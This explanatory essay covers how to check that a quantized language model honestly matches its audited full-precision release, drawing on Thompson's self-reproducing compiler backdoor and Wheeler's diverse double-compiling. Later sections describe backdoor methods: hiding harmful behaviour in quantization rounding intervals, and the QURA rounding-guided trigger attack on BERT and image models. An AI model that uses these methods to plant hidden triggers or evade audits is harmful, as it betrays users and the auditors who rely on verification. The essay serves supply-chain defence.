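# Checking that a quantized AI model matches its audited full-precision release: lessons from Thompson's compiler attack and diverse double-compiling

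## What does it mean for a quantized model to match its audited release?

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. To produce each piece of a reply, a computer combines the weights with an encoding of the user's text. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number. Auditors normally examine this full-precision release, and the developer may sign it so that users can confirm where it came from.

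Many users who rely on a model's audit run a different file from the one the auditors examined. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four, so that a model fits in the memory of a laptop or phone. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes the usual case on such devices as a copy with every weight rounded to one of sixteen values, which a third party often makes with a single command. If the third party added a trigger, meaning a phrase, date or other condition under which hidden malicious behaviour appears, the auditors could not have found it.

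Decades ago, Ken Thompson described a related problem, in which a compiler hid a backdoor in the programs it produced. David A. Wheeler's later remedy was to rebuild the compiler independently and compare the results. The obvious counterpart for a quantized model is to repeat the quantization and compare the files. How much that comparison could establish depends on how quantization changes the model's weights.

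### Rounding four weights

In the simplest scheme, the quantizer (the program that converts the model) picks a step size, divides every weight by it and rounds to the nearest whole number. It stores these whole numbers, called codes, and a single copy of the step size. Four bits can represent sixteen values, so 4-bit codes can run from -8 to 7.

For the weights 0.31, -0.12, 0.07 and -0.28, a step of 0.31/7, or about 0.0443, puts the largest weight exactly on the highest code, 7. When software runs the model, it multiplies each code by the step to restore an approximate weight.

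| Original weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored code | Restored weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.31 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.310 |
| -0.12 | -2.71 | -3 | -0.133 |
| 0.07 | 1.58 | 2 | 0.089 |
| -0.28 | -6.32 | -6 | -0.266 |

Quantization has changed the third weight by about a quarter of its size. With the step fixed, any value of this weight from about 0.066 to 0.111 (1.5 to 2.5 steps) gets the same code, 2. Nobody can therefore recover 0.07 from the quantized file, so a verifier has to start from the full-precision weights and quantize them. Whoever supplies those weights could also change 0.07 to 0.11 without changing the quantized file.

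Real formats share one step among a larger block of weights. If 32 four-bit weights share a 16-bit step, the block takes 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight. The popular Q4_K_M format uses 4.89 bits per weight for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and shrinks the model from 14.96 to 4.58 GiB, according to llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the better quantizers search for the step that gives the smallest total error in a block, instead of calculating it directly from the largest weight. They can also count errors in some weights more heavily than in others, using an importance matrix. Someone produces this matrix by running the model on sample text and recording which weights matter most to its computations.

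With a step of 0.04, the four weights get the codes 7, -3, 2 and -7. (The first would round to 8, which is above the maximum.) The restored values are 0.28, -0.12, 0.08 and -0.28, so two match the original weights exactly and the largest is off by 0.03. The squared errors add up to 0.0010, against 0.0007 for the original step of 0.31/7, so a quantizer that treats all four weights alike will keep the original step. Suppose instead that the importance matrix gives the first weight half the importance of the others. The weighted total for 0.04 drops to about 0.00055, so the quantizer chooses the smaller step. The fourth code then changes from -6 to -7, though both files are legitimate conversions of the same four weights.

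### From the developer's checkpoint to the download

Most of the evidence on rebuilding quantized models concerns GGUF, the single-file format used by llama.cpp. This open-source program runs language models on ordinary computers. Ollama, a tool built on llama.cpp, offers its own library of ready-made GGUF models. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide scan that found more than 320,000 publicly reachable self-hosted language-model services, 155,423 of them running Ollama.

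Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, from the Alibaba team behind the Qwen models, describes how to produce such a file for Qwen3-8B. A script first reads the checkpoint, the set of files the developer released, and writes the weights into a 16-bit GGUF file. The person converting can choose between two 16-bit number formats, or start from 32 bits, which the guide suggests is sometimes better. Optionally, a second program then runs the 16-bit model over a calibration text, cut into chunks, and saves the importance matrix. Finally, the quantizer takes the 16-bit file, the matrix if there is one, and the name of a preset such as Q4_K_M, and writes the quantized file that people download.

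Developers do some of this work themselves but leave much of it to others. Qwen withholds format mixtures that turn out not to work and suggests that users who want something else look in the community. According to Patodiya, model library operators and community volunteers produce the conversions. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied download records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Among the most-downloaded models there, the quantized share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three organisations that repackage other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, though their repackaging includes more than quantization.

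Comparing a copy of a model with another publisher's copy is rarely a useful check. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most popular language models, 61 came from at least two independent publishers. The audit also grouped files from different publishers that shared both the model and the nominal format, and in 724 of 738 groups no two publishers had a byte-identical file. Publishers had used different importance matrices, assigned different formats to some parts of the model, or written different metadata into the file. Differences between copies are therefore normal and are not evidence about either publisher's honesty.

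### The conversion as a formula

A useful check has to name everything that goes into the conversion. Liu and Tsai write it as a function, here with words in place of some of their symbols:

Q = T(W, recipe, calibration, non-weight parts; environment)

Q is the quantized model and T is the transformation that the quantizer performs. The inputs are these:

- W is the full-precision weights. For GGUF, that means the contents of the 16-bit file that enters the quantizer, which is already one conversion away from the developer's checkpoint.
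- The recipe is the choice of storage format for each tensor (array of weights) in the model, together with the quantizer's options. A preset such as Q4_K_M stands for a mixture of formats, and llama.cpp lets the user override it tensor by tensor. The GGUF specification from ggml, the software library underneath llama.cpp, leaves the mixture to whoever writes the file, so two files with the same label can follow different recipes.
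- The calibration input is the importance matrix, or nothing if the quantizer ran without one. It is the product of an earlier computation on W and a sample text.
- The non-weight parts include the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads, the chat template, which arranges a conversation in the layout the model expects, and metadata such as the model's name and licence. GGUF packs all of these into the same file as the weights.
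- The environment covers the quantizer's version, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

A semicolon separates the environment from the other four inputs because those describe what to compute, while the environment is where the computation happens. Ideally, the environment would have no effect, but it can change the output.

The formula gives "match" a precise meaning. An independent party rebuilds the quantized model by running the conversion again on the stated inputs, which produces a file Q′. The rebuild is a bit-for-bit match if every stored bit of the data under comparison is the same in Q′ and Q. Instead of comparing two multi-gigabyte files directly, the verifier can compute a cryptographic hash of each, H(Q′) and H(Q), and check that the hashes are equal. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and it should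 be infeasible to find two different inputs that produce the same string.

This is a stricter notion than similarity, and a narrower one than safety. Somebody who downloads a quantized copy of an audited model probably wants a yes to each of the following:

1. Is Q the honest conversion of W?
2. Is W harmless?
3. Does Q behave like W?

A rebuild checks only whether Q was converted honestly from W. Auditors have to judge whether W is harmless, and somebody has to test Q to learn whether it behaves like W.

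Patodiya's results show that an honest conversion can still perform badly. Of 305 builds of code-writing models in Ollama's official library, seven solved at most six of 164 programming problems. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights, and every tensor in Ollama's files was identical to the rebuilt one. The five files were therefore exact conversions, with no corrupted or altered weights, but they had been made without an importance matrix. For three of the failing versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding an importance matrix and changing nothing else raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 problems.

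Changes in safety behaviour are easier to miss than a broken model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the rate at which the model refused harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two quantization methods from outside the GGUF family. Refusal rates for the six Q4_K_M copies changed by less than three points, but Kadadekar still rejected one of them after direct safety tests.

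The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of them and an ordinary 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. The original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 24.2%. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M version shifted neither model. Random errors of the same size as the rounding error had an average effect near zero, so the shifts came from the particular way each weight happened to round. Kaya concludes that every build needs its own comparison with the original. These are small models, and the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. Still, an honest conversion is not enough to make an audit of W apply to Q, and a difference in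 behavior between Q and W is, on its own, poor evidence of tampering.

Behavioural tests cannot replace a rebuild. A copy that misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger may match the original on every test that lacks it, and the tester does not know what the trigger is.

### Two adversaries

A cheating quantizer starts from harmless weights but publishes a file that isn't their honest conversion. In the four-weight example, it might publish the codes 7, -3, 3 and -6, so that the third weight dequantizes to 0.133 instead of 0.089. Anyone who repeats the conversion with the same inputs, in an environment that gives the same honest result, gets a 2 where the published file has a 3, so the hashes differ. Any other edit to the codes would also change the hash, however small or cleverly placed it was.

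A malicious supplier of W can attack without tampering with the quantizer. Quantization maps all weights within an interval to the same code, so the supplier can choose codes that encode a harmful model, then adjust each full-precision weight within its interval until the 16-bit version passes an audit. Honest quantization discards these adjustments, and the harmful behaviour appears. A rebuild still reproduces the published file exactly, because Q really is the conversion of W. Liu and Tsai conclude that re-derivation cannot address this attack, and a more precise comparison would not change that.

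These roles often overlap in practice. Liu and Tsai point out that the party who quantizes a GGUF model usually also supplies the 16-bit conversion, the importance matrix and the non-weight parts. A dishonest quantizer could alter the 16-bit file and then quantize it faithfully, which would defeat any check that starts from that file. To rule this out, a verifier has to start from the developer's own checkpoint and repeat the first conversion as well. An attacker could also choose the importance matrix to steer the rounding. A rebuild with the same matrix would give the same result, so the verifier would learn which matrix the quantizer used but not whether it was benign.

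### What a signature leaves open

GGUF has a field for the name of the person who quantized the model, but whoever writes the file can put anything there. A digital signature is much stronger evidence of the file's origin. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Model developers have begun signing their releases this way.

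A signature on W, however, covers the hashes of the files the developer released. Even after an honest conversion, the hash of Q has no visible relation to the hash of W, so a user who holds Q has nothing to compare with the signed value. The signature also does not identify a correct Q indirectly, because honest conversions of one W can produce many different files, as the variety that Wang and Buyya found suggests.

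Liu and Tsai argue that a quantizer's signature on Q shows where the file came from but not how it was made. A dishonest quantizer can validly sign a backdoored file. Different parties also usually sign the full-precision release and Q, and neither party has vouched for the quantization step between them.

A developer who quantizes in-house and signs both files helps by removing the unknown third party. But the user and any outside auditor who examined W must still trust the developer's claim that Q came from W, and that claim is no more reliable than the machine and software that did the conversion. They can verify the claim without relying on the developer's word only if someone independent computes Q from W again and compares the hashes.

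## How did Thompson's compiler attack work, and how does diverse double-compiling detect it?

Repeating a conversion is a weak check if the original tool and the one used to repeat it are corrupt in the same way. Programmers met this problem decades ago with compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run.

Source code is text that people can read and review. A compiler translates it into an executable, a sequence of machine instructions that people find very hard to read. Security reviewers therefore mostly study the source and assume that the executable matches it. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) defines an executable as corresponding to its source if running it always does what the source specifies. He calls any other executable corrupted, even if the mismatch is accidental.

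A compiler is itself an executable, so it also had to be compiled. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, then use each version to compile the source of the next. The current executable therefore depends on a long series of earlier ones, and a reviewer who reads only the newest source learns nothing about them.

### Thompson's three stages

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), shows how to hide a backdoor in such a chain. It builds the attack in three stages.

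Thompson starts with a self-reproducing program, which prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can't simply quote its whole text, because the quotation would have to contain itself. The usual solution, which Cox (2023) explains in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, is to store the text once, with a placeholder where the stored text itself belongs. The program prints the stored text and, on reaching the placeholder, prints the stored text again. Thompson needed two properties of such programs: another program can easily write one, and they can carry any amount of extra code, which they copy along with the rest.

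Thompson's next stage shows how a compiler's executable can retain a fact after it has been removed from the source. In C, `\n` stands for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler's source can define `\n` in terms of itself, in effect "for `\n`, output `\n`", because the older compiler that translates this line already contains the character's number. Suppose developers want to add `\v`, for a vertical tab. The old compiler rejects any source that uses `\v`, so they first write the character's number, 11, into the source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with `\v`, and the compiler still produces 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each executable passes it on to the next. Thompson called this the closest thing to a "learning" program he had seen.

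In the final stage, Thompson hid a backdoor in the C compiler. He added code that recognized the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and compiled it into a version that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he added a second trigger, which recognized the source of the compiler itself. When that trigger fired, the compiler inserted both pieces of malicious code into its output. The inserted code had to contain a copy of itself, which is why he needed the self-reproducing program.

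Thompson then only had to compile the altered source once, install the resulting compiler and delete his additions from the source. From then on, anyone who used the installed compiler to recompile the clean source got another compiler with both triggers in it. Every new copy of `login` had the backdoor, even though the source of both `login` and the compiler was clean.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they don't trust. He added that he could have picked any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, a loader, or even a processor's microcode.

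Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report on the security of Multics, an early operating system, but could not identify the report more exactly. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had written it in 1974. According to Wheeler, they pointed out that the Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I, so a trap door in it could maintain itself when the compiler was recompiled. They thought such a trap door was much more complex than the others they had studied, but quite practical.

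### What happened when Thompson tried it

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Cox asked, and published it that October with a line-by-line explanation. The files date from June 1975, eight years before the lecture, and contain 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. The method is cruder than the lecture might suggest. As the compiler reads each line of a program, the added code compares it with a fixed line from `login`. If they match, the code appends a few statements that make "codenih" a valid password for any existing account. It recognizes the compiler's own source the same way, by matching a few distinctive lines. The code does nothing when a user asks to see the compiler's intermediate text, because its additions would be visible there.

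Cox ran the code on an emulated Unix system of the period. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the backdoored one 12,918. Compiling the clean source with the backdoored compiler again produced a 12,918-byte file. It differed from the compiler that produced it only in a stored file name, and after one more round of compilation the copies were identical. Cox then rebuilt `login` from clean source and logged in as administrator with Thompson's password. He also wrote a similar backdoor for the present-day Go compiler, and it too survived a rebuild from clean source.

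In the 1970s, Thompson tried the attack on a neighbouring group at Bell Labs, known as PWB. According to Cox's reconstruction from several accounts, he induced the group to copy his compiler, and their `login` program eventually acquired the backdoor. But his version had a bug that added an extra zero byte to the stored text at every recompilation. The group noticed that their compiler kept growing and experimented with it until they broke the self-reproduction, which left them with a clean compiler.

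It is less clear whether they knew they had found an attack. The 2009 dissertation stated that nobody detected it. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* corrects this, citing a 2021 message in which Thompson said he wasn't sure the group ever realised what was going on. The published code does not have the bug. Wheeler warns against counting on future attackers to make a similar mistake, since they can easily test whether a compiler reproduces itself exactly.

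### Why simpler checks fail

A user who suspects a compiler could recompile it from source, but if the only compiler available is the suspect one, it will insert the backdoor into the new executable. Comparing the executable with the source by hand is impractical for a program as large as a compiler.

The user cannot detect tampering just by compiling the source with an unrelated compiler and checking whether the two executables match. Different compilers translate the same source into different instructions, so the files will differ even if nobody has tampered with either. The user would then have to show that two different executables behave identically, and no procedure can do this for all programs. Wheeler gives the standard argument. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write two programs that each run it on the pair of them, then behave differently if the result is "equivalent"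 and identically if the result is "different", so either result would be wrong.

The user could also replace the suspect compiler with the other one, but that only changes which executable the user has to trust completely.

### The steps of diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) avoids the problem of equivalence by comparing files that should be identical if nobody has tampered with them. Henry Spencer suggested it in a very short posting in 1998. Wheeler named it, developed it in a 2005 paper and then in his dissertation, and was the first to demonstrate it publicly.

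In his notation, c(s, b) is the executable that results when compiler b translates source s. The method involves five items:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | the compiler executable under test |
| sA | the source from which somebody supposedly built cA |
| cP | the "parent", the compiler executable that supposedly translated sA into cA |
| sP | the parent's source |
| cT | a separate compiler that the tester trusts |

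The tester does the following:

1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: stage1 = c(sP, cT).
2. Use the result to compile the source of the compiler under test: stage2 = c(sA, stage1).
3. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

These steps follow the supposed history of cA, except that the trusted compiler replaces the "grandparent" cGP, which originally built the parent:

| Claimed history | DDC |
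|---|---|
| cP = c(sP, cGP) | stage1 = c(sP, cT) |
| cA = c(sA, cP) | stage2 = c(sA, stage1) |

Two different compilers produced cP and stage1, so they will almost certainly contain different instructions. But if both compilers translated sP faithfully, cP and stage1 should behave the same way. When each one compiles sA, their outputs, cA and stage2, should therefore be identical.

Often the parent's source and the source under test are the same (sP = sA). Developers who improve their compiler's optimisation tend to compile the new source twice, the second time with the compiler produced by the first compilation, so that the released compiler benefits from the improvement.

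Cox's files show how DDC would catch Thompson's attack. Suppose a tester has the 12,918-byte suspect executable and the clean source, and uses an unrelated C compiler as cT. Compiling the source with cT would produce stage1, a working compiler without the backdoor, though its instructions would differ from the ordinary clean compiler's. Compiling the source again with stage1 would produce stage2, the ordinary clean compiler. At 10,724 bytes, it would not match the suspect file. Thompson's code gets into a new compiler only when an infected compiler compiles the source, and neither compilation in this test uses one.

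Before DDC, Wheeler strongly recommends a regeneration check, which he compares to the control in an experiment. The tester repeats the claimed build exactly, with the original parent compiler and settings, and checks whether it produces cA again. If it doesn't, the tester is missing some input to the build, and DDC would fail for the same reason.

Passing the regeneration check is not evidence that a compiler has no backdoor, since Cox's backdoored compiler regenerated itself perfectly from clean source. Many compiler developers run a similar test, compiling a compiler with itself and looking for changes in the output, and Thompson's corrected code would pass that as well. DDC adds a compiler from outside the suspect chain.

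### What the three proofs establish

Wheeler backed the method with three formal proofs. An automated theorem prover found them, and a separate program checked every step.

The central proof shows that if stage2 and cA are identical, then cA corresponds exactly to sA. It assumes that cT translates sP accurately and that sP describes a compiler able to translate sA accurately. Under these assumptions, stage1 is an accurate translation of sP, so it translates sA accurately, and stage2 therefore corresponds to sA. If cA has the same bits as stage2, it corresponds to sA too.

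The proof also depends on a trustworthy comparison and a genuine copy of cA. A corrupted operating system could give the tester a clean copy and run a different one the rest of the time. To prevent this, Wheeler proposes shutting the system down and reading the file directly from storage.

Another of the proofs shows that honest compilers must produce a match, provided that the claimed history is true and some further conditions hold. If they rarely matched, the previous result would be of little use. The most demanding condition is that the parent's source, sP, must be portable and deterministic when it processes sA. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same output, and "portable" means that this holds across all the compilers and machines used in the test and the original build.

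Wheeler illustrates the condition with a small C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. The program turns 5 into 6 whichever correct compiler translates it. If the input is 2,147,483,648, different compilers may give different results, because the C standard guarantees only that its basic integer type can hold 16-bit numbers. The program is therefore portable for 5 but not for the larger number, and DDC needs the parent to be portable for only one input, sA. The parent may use random numbers, for example, as long as they don't affect its output or the tester can fix their starting value. Neither cT nor the grandparent has to be deterministic.

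The same proof assumes that the parent executable, cP, corresponds to its source, sP. The remaining proof shows that this is true if the grandparent compiler, cGP, translated sP accurately.

A match establishes that the executable corresponds to its source, given the assumptions of the central proof, which do not include determinism. A mismatch is much less informative, because it shows only that at least one condition for equality has failed. The cause might be Thompson's attack or an unrecorded setting. An executable that corresponds perfectly to its source can still fail the test, for instance because somebody added unused data to the end of the file.

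### Different compilers, and what "trusted" means

Wheeler explains that DDC works even though different compilers produce different output, because the tester never compares the trusted compiler's own output, stage1, with anything. Stage1 could even contain instructions for a different type of processor. If two compilers translate a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, the resulting executables will differ, but both will print 4. In DDC, the program is a compiler, and its output is another executable.

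Wheeler calls something "trusted" if there is justified confidence that it contains no triggers and payloads that would affect the result of DDC. A payload is the harmful action that a trigger sets off. The trusted compiler may have bugs, or even backdoors aimed at other programs, because it only has to translate sP correctly. It can also be slow and leave out most of the language, which makes it easier to check than a compiler for everyday use.

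Much of the confidence comes from diversity. A compiler from an unrelated organisation is less likely to contain the same backdoor. A compiler much older than the one under test is a particularly good choice if the tester can show that the old copy is genuine, because its authors could hardly have prepared an attack on a program that did not exist yet. Wheeler also suggests running the test on a different operating system or processor, or rewriting the source into an equivalent form that hidden triggers no longer match.

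An attacker's best way to defeat DDC is to corrupt the trusted compiler too, so that it changes the output in exactly the same way. The attacker usually has to do this without knowing which compiler the tester will use. The tester may choose one after the attack, write a private one for the test, or repeat the test with several. Cox adds that the tester needn't know in advance which compiler to suspect. If the final files agree, either both compilers are clean or both have the same backdoor.

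Wheeler compares a successful test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, because hardly anyone will have proved that the trusted compiler is clean.

### The objection from N-version programming

Some experimental evidence counts against relying on diversity. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and a voting mechanism accepts the majority's answer. This works best if the teams' mistakes are independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which different versions failed on the same input more often than they would have if the mistakes were independent. Separately written compilers may share faults too.

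Wheeler replies that DDC looks for backdoors rather than mistakes. Two programmers can easily make mistakes on the same difficult part of a specification, but two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same backdoor by accident, because making one that recognises its own compiler and copies itself takes deliberate and clever programming. Knight and Leveson also ran their programs on a million test cases, while the only input that matters in DDC is the pair sP and sA.

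Wheeler concedes that DDC would report a match if both compilers mistranslated the source in the same way. He expects this to be rare in mature compilers, and it would be an ordinary bug rather than Thompson's attack.

This seems a good answer for accidents. One attacker could still have deliberately corrupted both compilers, but Knight and Leveson's experiment has no bearing on that. The defence against such an attack is to choose the trusted compiler carefully.

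### Four compilers put to the test

Wheeler began with tcc, a small C compiler. He used GCC, the standard free compiler collection, to build version 0.9.20 of tcc, then used each version to build the next until he had 0.9.22. He treated that executable as the suspect and GCC as the trusted compiler. The regeneration check succeeded, but the first DDC attempt produced a mismatch.

After a long search, Wheeler found two causes of the mismatch. tcc mishandled a certain conversion between number sizes, so a tcc that had compiled itself wrote some instructions in a six-byte form where a GCC-compiled tcc used an equivalent three-byte form. tcc also stored a particular kind of number in twelve bytes but set only ten of them, leaving leftover data in the other two. Wheeler changed the source slightly to avoid both problems, and the compiler and its support library then matched exactly.

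This result shows that the method works on a real compiler and is sensitive enough to expose a bug whose only effect on tcc's own code was to make a few instructions longer. It is no evidence against a backdoor in GCC, because GCC both started the chain and served as the trusted compiler.

To test whether DDC catches a real attack, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers written by another researcher, Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Wheeler adapted both to the Common Lisp dialect and used an existing Common Lisp system as the trusted compiler. The two compilers produced identical code for a program that computes factorials, and both could regenerate themselves from the correct source. But when they compiled a small login program, the corrupted one replaced the word "correct" in the program's message with "incorrect". DDC's stage2 was identical to the correct compiler and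 different from the corrupted one. A listing of the differences immediately revealed code that checked for the login program, which has no legitimate purpose in a compiler.

Wheeler used GCC to test whether DDC works on a large, widely used compiler. He and a colleague first tried to reproduce the GCC executable that came with Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. They failed, even with help from an engineer at Red Hat, because the Fedora project had not recorded everything that went into the build. Wheeler therefore made his own test case by compiling the source of GCC 3.0.4 with Fedora's newer GCC, then compiling it again with the result. His trusted compiler was version 11.0 of Intel's icc. It was unlikely to share much code with GCC, because Intel is a separate organisation and copying GCC's code into a proprietary product would have broken GCC's licence.

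Wheeler had to overcome several obstacles unrelated to any attack. The finished compiler contained the name of the directory where he had built it, so the test had to use the same name. The build instructions relied on an outdated option of a standard utility. The hardest problem to find was that GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, copied one support library from the previous stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. Once Wheeler forced a rebuild of that library, DDC reproduced the GCC compiler bit for bit. The test did not cover the assembler, the linker or the operating system, though he argues that a tester could include them with more work.

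These demonstrations show that DDC is feasible for a large compiler when the tester controls the whole build. They give less reason to expect success with executables that others have already published, since the attempt on Fedora's GCC failed for lack of records. In both C cases, an untampered compiler also failed to match at first, and finding out why took a great deal of work. For software that nobody can rebuild exactly, Wheeler describes a looser standard, the "semantically equivalent" build, which allows differences that should not affect how a program runs.

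### GNU Mes and bootstrappable builds

As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of DDC on an executable by someone other than him was on GNU Mes. GNU Mes combines a small C compiler with an interpreter for the language Scheme, and developers use it as a starting point for rebuilding an entire operating system, GNU Guix, from source. It is part of a wider effort called bootstrappable builds, which tries to minimise the executables that people must accept without being able to rebuild them. Some starting point always remains, and DDC offers a way to check it.

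The Mes developers compiled the Mes source on three Linux-based systems, Guix, Nix and Debian, with a different major version of GCC on each. All three routes produced the same Mes C compiler, bit for bit. The developers later got the same result with tcc, though Wheeler found few details about that test.

Wheeler welcomes the result but thinks it adds only limited confidence. The three main tests all used GCC, and the systems shared many other components, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library. A backdoor old enough to be in all three versions of GCC could have affected each test in the same way. A compiler with a separate history would strengthen the evidence.

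The developers of Go found another way to deal with self-compiling compilers. Cox, who worked on the language, explains that each version of the Go compiler is built with an earlier release, going back to Go 1.4, which was written in C. Anyone can repeat the whole sequence without a compiler having to compile itself, but they still need a trustworthy C compiler for the first step.

### What a match leaves to the reviewer

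DDC does not show that a compiler is harmless. If a compiler's source contains an unwelcome feature, an executable that corresponds to that source will have it too, and the files will match. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, one version of which quietly added calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled. DDC would not typically detect such a feature.

Somebody therefore has to read the parent's source, sP, as well as sA. If sP contains malicious code, both cP and stage1 will contain it, and both may corrupt their output in the same way. In a related trick that Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, an attacker adds a self-perpetuating backdoor to the source of one release and removes it from the next. The later release has clean source, but its executable inherits the backdoor from the compiler that built it. A reviewer who reads only the source from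 before and after the attack will miss the backdoor. In his view, the safest defence is to run DDC on every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

Reviewing source code can also miss malicious behavior. Wheeler points to programming contests in which entrants write malicious code that looks innocent. But source is far easier to review than machine instructions, and developers already know how to review it. A match establishes that the executable does what the source specifies, so developers can rely on their review of the source when they run the executable. They still have to judge whether the source is harmless.

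## Which parts of diverse double-compiling carry over to quantization?

Wheeler's method needs a program that turns one file into another, the source code of that program, and an independent way to build it. The program doesn't have to be a compiler. The quantizer in llama.cpp is a C++ program that reads full-precision weights and writes a smaller file, so it fits the description.

Liu and Tsai arrive at rebuilding by a different route. They start from reproducible builds, the practice of arranging software builds so that anyone who repeats one gets the same bytes, and they do not cite Wheeler. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian pass such a test, by their account. A reproducible build resembles Wheeler's regeneration check, because it repeats the original process with equivalent tools. DDC deliberately changes one of the tools. Neither Wheeler nor Liu and Tsai work out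 what that change would mean for a quantized model, but the terms line up fairly well:

| Symbol | In DDC | For a quantized model |
|---|---|---|
| sP | source of the parent compiler | source of the quantizer |
| cT | trusted compiler | an independently chosen C++ compiler |
| stage1 | parent compiler, rebuilt with cT | quantizer, built with that C++ compiler |
| sA | source of the compiler under test | full-precision weights W, with the recipe, importance matrix and non-weight parts |
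| stage2 | rebuilt compiler | rebuilt model, Q′ |
| cA | compiler under test | published model, Q |
| cP | original parent compiler | the publisher's copy of the quantizer |
| cGP | compiler that built the parent | compiler that built the publisher's quantizer |

The verifier compiles the quantizer's source with the chosen compiler, which is the only compilation in the check. The verifier then runs the resulting quantizer on W and the other inputs to produce Q′, and compares Q′ with Q.

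Wheeler's central proof carries over to quantization. If the chosen compiler translates the quantizer's source accurately, the new quantizer does what its source specifies. Its output, Q′, is then the file that the source specifies for W, and if Q has the same bits, it is that file too. As in DDC, the two quantizers' machine instructions can differ.

The check is weaker for quantization than for compilers in one respect. A published standard defines what a C program means, whichever compiler translates it, but no standard defines which 4-bit file is correct for a given set of weights. The GGUF format determines how to store codes and step sizes but not how to choose them, so "honest conversion" can only mean whatever a particular quantizer version does.

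A match is also less useful for quantization than for compilers. Once DDC has tied a compiler to its source, a reviewer can read the source. Nobody can read W that way, and auditors depend heavily on testing the model's behavior. A match traces Q back to the weights they examined, but it cannot improve their audit.

### A tampered model does not infect the next one

Thompson's backdoor survived because the infected compiler built its own successor. A quantizer does not quantize itself. Each conversion starts from full-precision weights and the quantizer's executable, not from earlier quantized models. If somebody tampers with Q, the next person to convert W with a clean quantizer still gets a clean file.

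People can still pass the damage on by hand, for example by fine-tuning Q or converting it to another format. But that is ordinary copying, and anyone who starts again from W avoids the damage.

Tampering with a quantized model is therefore like a simpler attack that Wheeler distinguishes from Thompson's, in which an attacker replaces a program's executable with a malicious one. Recompiling the source and comparing the results exposes the swap if the compiler is deterministic. Even if nobody notices the swap, compiling the next version will often remove the malicious code. The equivalent test for a quantized model is to quantize the audited release once more with a clean quantizer and compare the results. The verifier needs to do more only if the quantizer itself might be corrupt.

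### A backdoor made of rounding choices

In the four-weight example with a step of 0.31/7, the third weight comes to 1.58 steps. Ordinary rounding gives it the code 2, but the code 1 is also less than one step away. The second and fourth weights can also be rounded either up or down, while the first is exactly 7 steps. So there are eight ways to round these four weights without moving any of them by a full step. A model with a billion weights has astronomically many such roundings, and an attacker can search among them for one that contains a trigger.

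Chen, Zhang and colleagues built such an attack, QURA, in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025). Liu and Tsai cite it as a natural attack for a cheating quantizer. The victim supplies a trained, harmless model and a small sample of unlabelled data, which many quantizers legitimately require for calibration. QURA copies the sample and adds a trigger to the copy. For each weight, it then estimates how rounding up or down would affect the model's response to the trigger and its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

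The same rounding direction often serves both the trigger and the model's accuracy, and QURA uses it. Where the two conflict, QURA rounds a small share of the weights in the direction that helps the trigger and uses the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy. The attacker doesn't have to see the model or the data, because the malicious code runs unattended during the conversion.

Chen and colleagues tested QURA on three image classifiers and on BERT, an older language model that they used to classify texts. The image trigger was a small patch in the corner of the picture, and the text trigger was a short phrase at the beginning. An attack succeeded if the trigger made the model choose the attacker's label. These are some of the results at 4 bits:

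| Model and dataset | Accuracy, ordinary 4-bit copy | Accuracy, QURA copy | Trigger success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (images) | 91.60% | 91.37% | 87.77% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 (images) | 64.08% | 63.22% | 100.00% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 (images) | 79.42% | 83.78% | 99.98% |
| BERT, SST-2 (film reviews) | 85.25% | 84.93% | 100.00% |
| BERT, IMDb (film reviews) | 90.75% | 90.80% | 85.18% |

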